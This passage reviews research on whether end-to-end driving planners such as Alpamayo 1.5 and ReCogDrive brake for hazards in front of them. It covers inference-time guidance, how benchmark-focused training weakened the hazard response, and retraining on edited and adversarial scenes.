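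Cercola and colleagues tried to change Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning by turning a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance rose by 0.41 m. This is weak evidence of a disconnect between the reasoning and the plans, because at 8 m most plans were already braking almost to a standstill and a stronger warning could change little. Repeating the test at 20 m would be more informative.

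### Steering the plan while it forms

If the hazard registers and the reasoning is often right, the path generator may simply be unable to produce a stop. To test this, Cercola and colleagues left all of Alpamayo 1.5's weights unchanged and intervened while it generated the plan. At each step, the generator moves a rough path a little closer to a finished one. They added a push to that step:

next path = current path + the model's own step − η · ∇E(current path)

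E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point in front of the obstacle. Its gradient, ∇E, gives the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it shortens the path. The factor η controls how much the path is shortened. The main experiment supplied the obstacle's exact position and length.

| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that overlap the obstacle, original CARLA sites | 58.1% | 14.5% |
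| Plans that overlap the obstacle, new CARLA sites | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Collisions in closed loop, scenes that require braking | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In 21.5% of the 273 real scenes, all six unguided plans the model sampled overlapped the object ahead, so choosing the best of them would not have avoided the overlap. Guidance cleared 91% of those scenes.

Cercola and colleagues conclude that the generator can brake safely but that the hazard has too little influence on it. The guidance result alone gives only limited support for this, because strong enough guidance would shorten any path, whatever the generator had learned. The generator also nearly stops for obstacles 8 m away without guidance, which is better evidence that it can brake. The guided car stopped with a median of 18 m to spare, so the experiment shows that guidance can make the plan safe, but not that the car would drive sensibly.

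In the real scenes, the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object ahead (0.01). However, none of those scenes required braking, so a good planner could show the same pattern. The matched CARLA scenes are much stronger evidence.

#### Guidance without outside information

On the road, nobody can supply the exact position of each obstacle, so Cercola and colleagues trained small add-on networks to estimate it from Alpamayo 1.5's own image signals. At the new sites, a version that first averaged the signals over the image cut overlaps from 65.0% to 28.6%. A version that kept track of where in the image each signal came from cut them to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% with exact positions. The planner's internal signals therefore contain most of the information needed to stop.

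The add-on didn't transfer to another simulator with more realistic images. Retraining it there restored its ability to find vehicles, but it still couldn't reliably tell a stopped car from one driving ahead, which it would need to do to drive in traffic without braking for every car it follows.

### How training can weaken the response

Versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM from several stages of training are public, so Theodoridis and colleagues could check when the response was lost. ReCogDrive's vision-language model first learned driving tasks, including planning. The planner then learned to imitate human drivers, and was finally trained with reinforcement learning to get a high NAVSIM score. The table shows how much the share of safe plans rose, in percentage points, when the policy could see an object two seconds ahead. It covers only cars travelling below 20 km/h, because the gain was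 close to zero at higher speeds.

| Version | NAVSIM score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, driving tasks | 84.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement | 90.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement | 91.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

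The benchmark score rose at every stage while the response to hazards shrank. This is plausible, since emergencies are rare in the training data and the score rewards progress. But the biggest drop, between ReCogDrive's first two versions, may have another cause, because the part of the model that outputs the path also changed. The response was already weak at the start, so later training can't fully explain the weakness.

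Reinforcement learning doesn't have to weaken a response. Alpamayo 1.5 had additional reinforcement learning, partly to make its plans follow its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected it three to five times as much as it affected Alpamayo-R1. The two models differ in other ways too, but the aim of the training probably matters.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, changed that aim directly. Across 200 scenes, they found that reinforcement learning often brought Alpamayo's paths closer to the human's even when its reasoning did not improve or got worse. They then trained a planner with a reward for reasoning that fits the images, follows logically from step to step and matches the action. On edited images of rare situations, this planner was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing planner.

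### Teaching ReCogDrive to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues also tried to restore the response by training on edited scenes. They started from the imitation version of ReCogDrive and first considered reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive's method draws a group of plans for each scene and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, so the planner learns nothing from a scene where all the plans get the same score.

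In 300 scenes with an inserted hazard, only 12.7% of groups of eight plans had any difference in score. With 32 plans per group, the share rose to 26.3%, but just 1.3% of groups contained a safe plan that training would have made more likely. For cars there was no usable difference at any group size. The planner hardly ever produced a braking plan, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen braking. The NAVSIM score also sometimes rewarded the wrong plan, because its simulated car can miss or merely graze a pedestrian when the planned path runs straight into them.

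The alternative was to show the planner what to do. No human had driven the edited scenes, so Theodoridis and colleagues constructed a target path for each one. They kept the route that the human had driven and changed only the speed along it. The car brakes steadily so as to stop 1 m before the object:

a = min(v² / (2 · Δs), 8 m/s²)

s(t) = v · t − ½ · a · t², until the car stops

Here v is the car's speed, Δs is the distance to the stopping point, and s(t) is how far the car has moved after t seconds. A car at 8 m/s with a pedestrian 12 m ahead of its bumper has 11 m to stop, so it brakes at 64/22 = 2.9 m/s² and stops after 2.75 seconds. They kept examples where even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision, because these still train the planner to brake as hard as it can.

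Theodoridis and colleagues added the harmless scenes, which had the same objects off the car's path, to training so that the planner wouldn't learn to brake for traces of editing. In those scenes, the correct plan was the human driver's recorded path. Each round of training used 11,742 each of hazardous, harmless and unedited scenes. They trained only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the path, for just 276 update steps.

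| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans from seeing the object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Change in contact speed from seeing the object | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| NAVSIM score | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Progress term of that score | 80.6 | 79.3 |

The gain is an average over all three objects and all four distances, including some collisions that no braking could prevent. It is very large for so little training, but blind plans almost never avoid the object by chance, so more than half of the plans probably remain unsafe.

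The planner also didn't start driving much more cautiously. It planned to travel at least 20% less than before in only 0.9% of cases on the unedited versions of the test scenes. The published results don't include the most direct test for needless braking, which would place the same figures in new scenes, beside the road where they pose no hazard.

The part of ReCogDrive that processes images stayed unchanged throughout, so its output must already have contained enough information to tell that the path was blocked. This agrees with what Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo 1.5. ReCogDrive had mainly lacked examples of how to use that information.

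### Retests with animals and real vehicles

A planner can do well on edited test scenes because it recognises the particular objects used in training. To check for this, Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a camel, horse, cow, roe deer or sheep into the car's path in 291 scenes. The edited training scenes had contained no animals. After training, seeing the animal raised the share of safe plans by 28.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 before. The planner had therefore learned something more general than braking for people and cars, although it responded less strongly to animals.

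The animals were rendered by the same procedure as the training objects, so this retest can't rule out that the planner is responding to traces of the editing. The 308 scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead can rule this out, because they change only the ego status, not the images. In those scenes, retraining raised the share of safe plans from 6.8% to 54.2% and cut the average contact speed from 21.4 to 14.3 km/h. The highest share that braking could achieve is 75%, because in a quarter of cases the vehicle is half a second away and contact is unavoidable.

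Neither retest shows how the retrained planner responds to a real pedestrian, because the first used new animals that were edited into the input and the second used real vehicles of a familiar kind. Erasing pedestrians from real recordings, as Yang and colleagues did, would test this. The edit would then be in the blind input, so if the planner had learned to respond to traces of editing, it would look worse instead of better.

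### Whether such training works in closed loop

Theodoridis and colleagues scored only single plans. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained two other planners on generated hazards and then let them drive. They rebuilt ordinary nuScenes recordings in 3D, put one recorded vehicle on a collision course and computed a path that avoids the collision by steering or braking. They trained each planner on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 real scenes.

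On *NeuroNCAP*, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved only modestly, even though its single plans in new hazard scenes had become much better. SparseDrive may have improved more because it chooses among stored path shapes, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones to its original 18. Before that, it may have had no suitable manoeuvre to choose, whatever its cameras showed.

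SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after two rounds of training and then got worse, and the reported 28.2% comes from that best version. If Theocharous and colleagues picked it by its *NeuroNCAP* result, the figure is somewhat optimistic. UniAD's result shows more generally that a repair that looks successful in single plans may do little once the car drives.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tailors hazards to each planner instead of using the same ones for every planner. The method searches for movements of another vehicle that make a simplified copy of the planner fail, and discards any scene without a safe escape. Training then concentrates on situations that the planner handles badly. A paired test for such a planner would need hazards from another source, because good results on the same kind of attack might only mean that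 the planner had learned to counter that attack.
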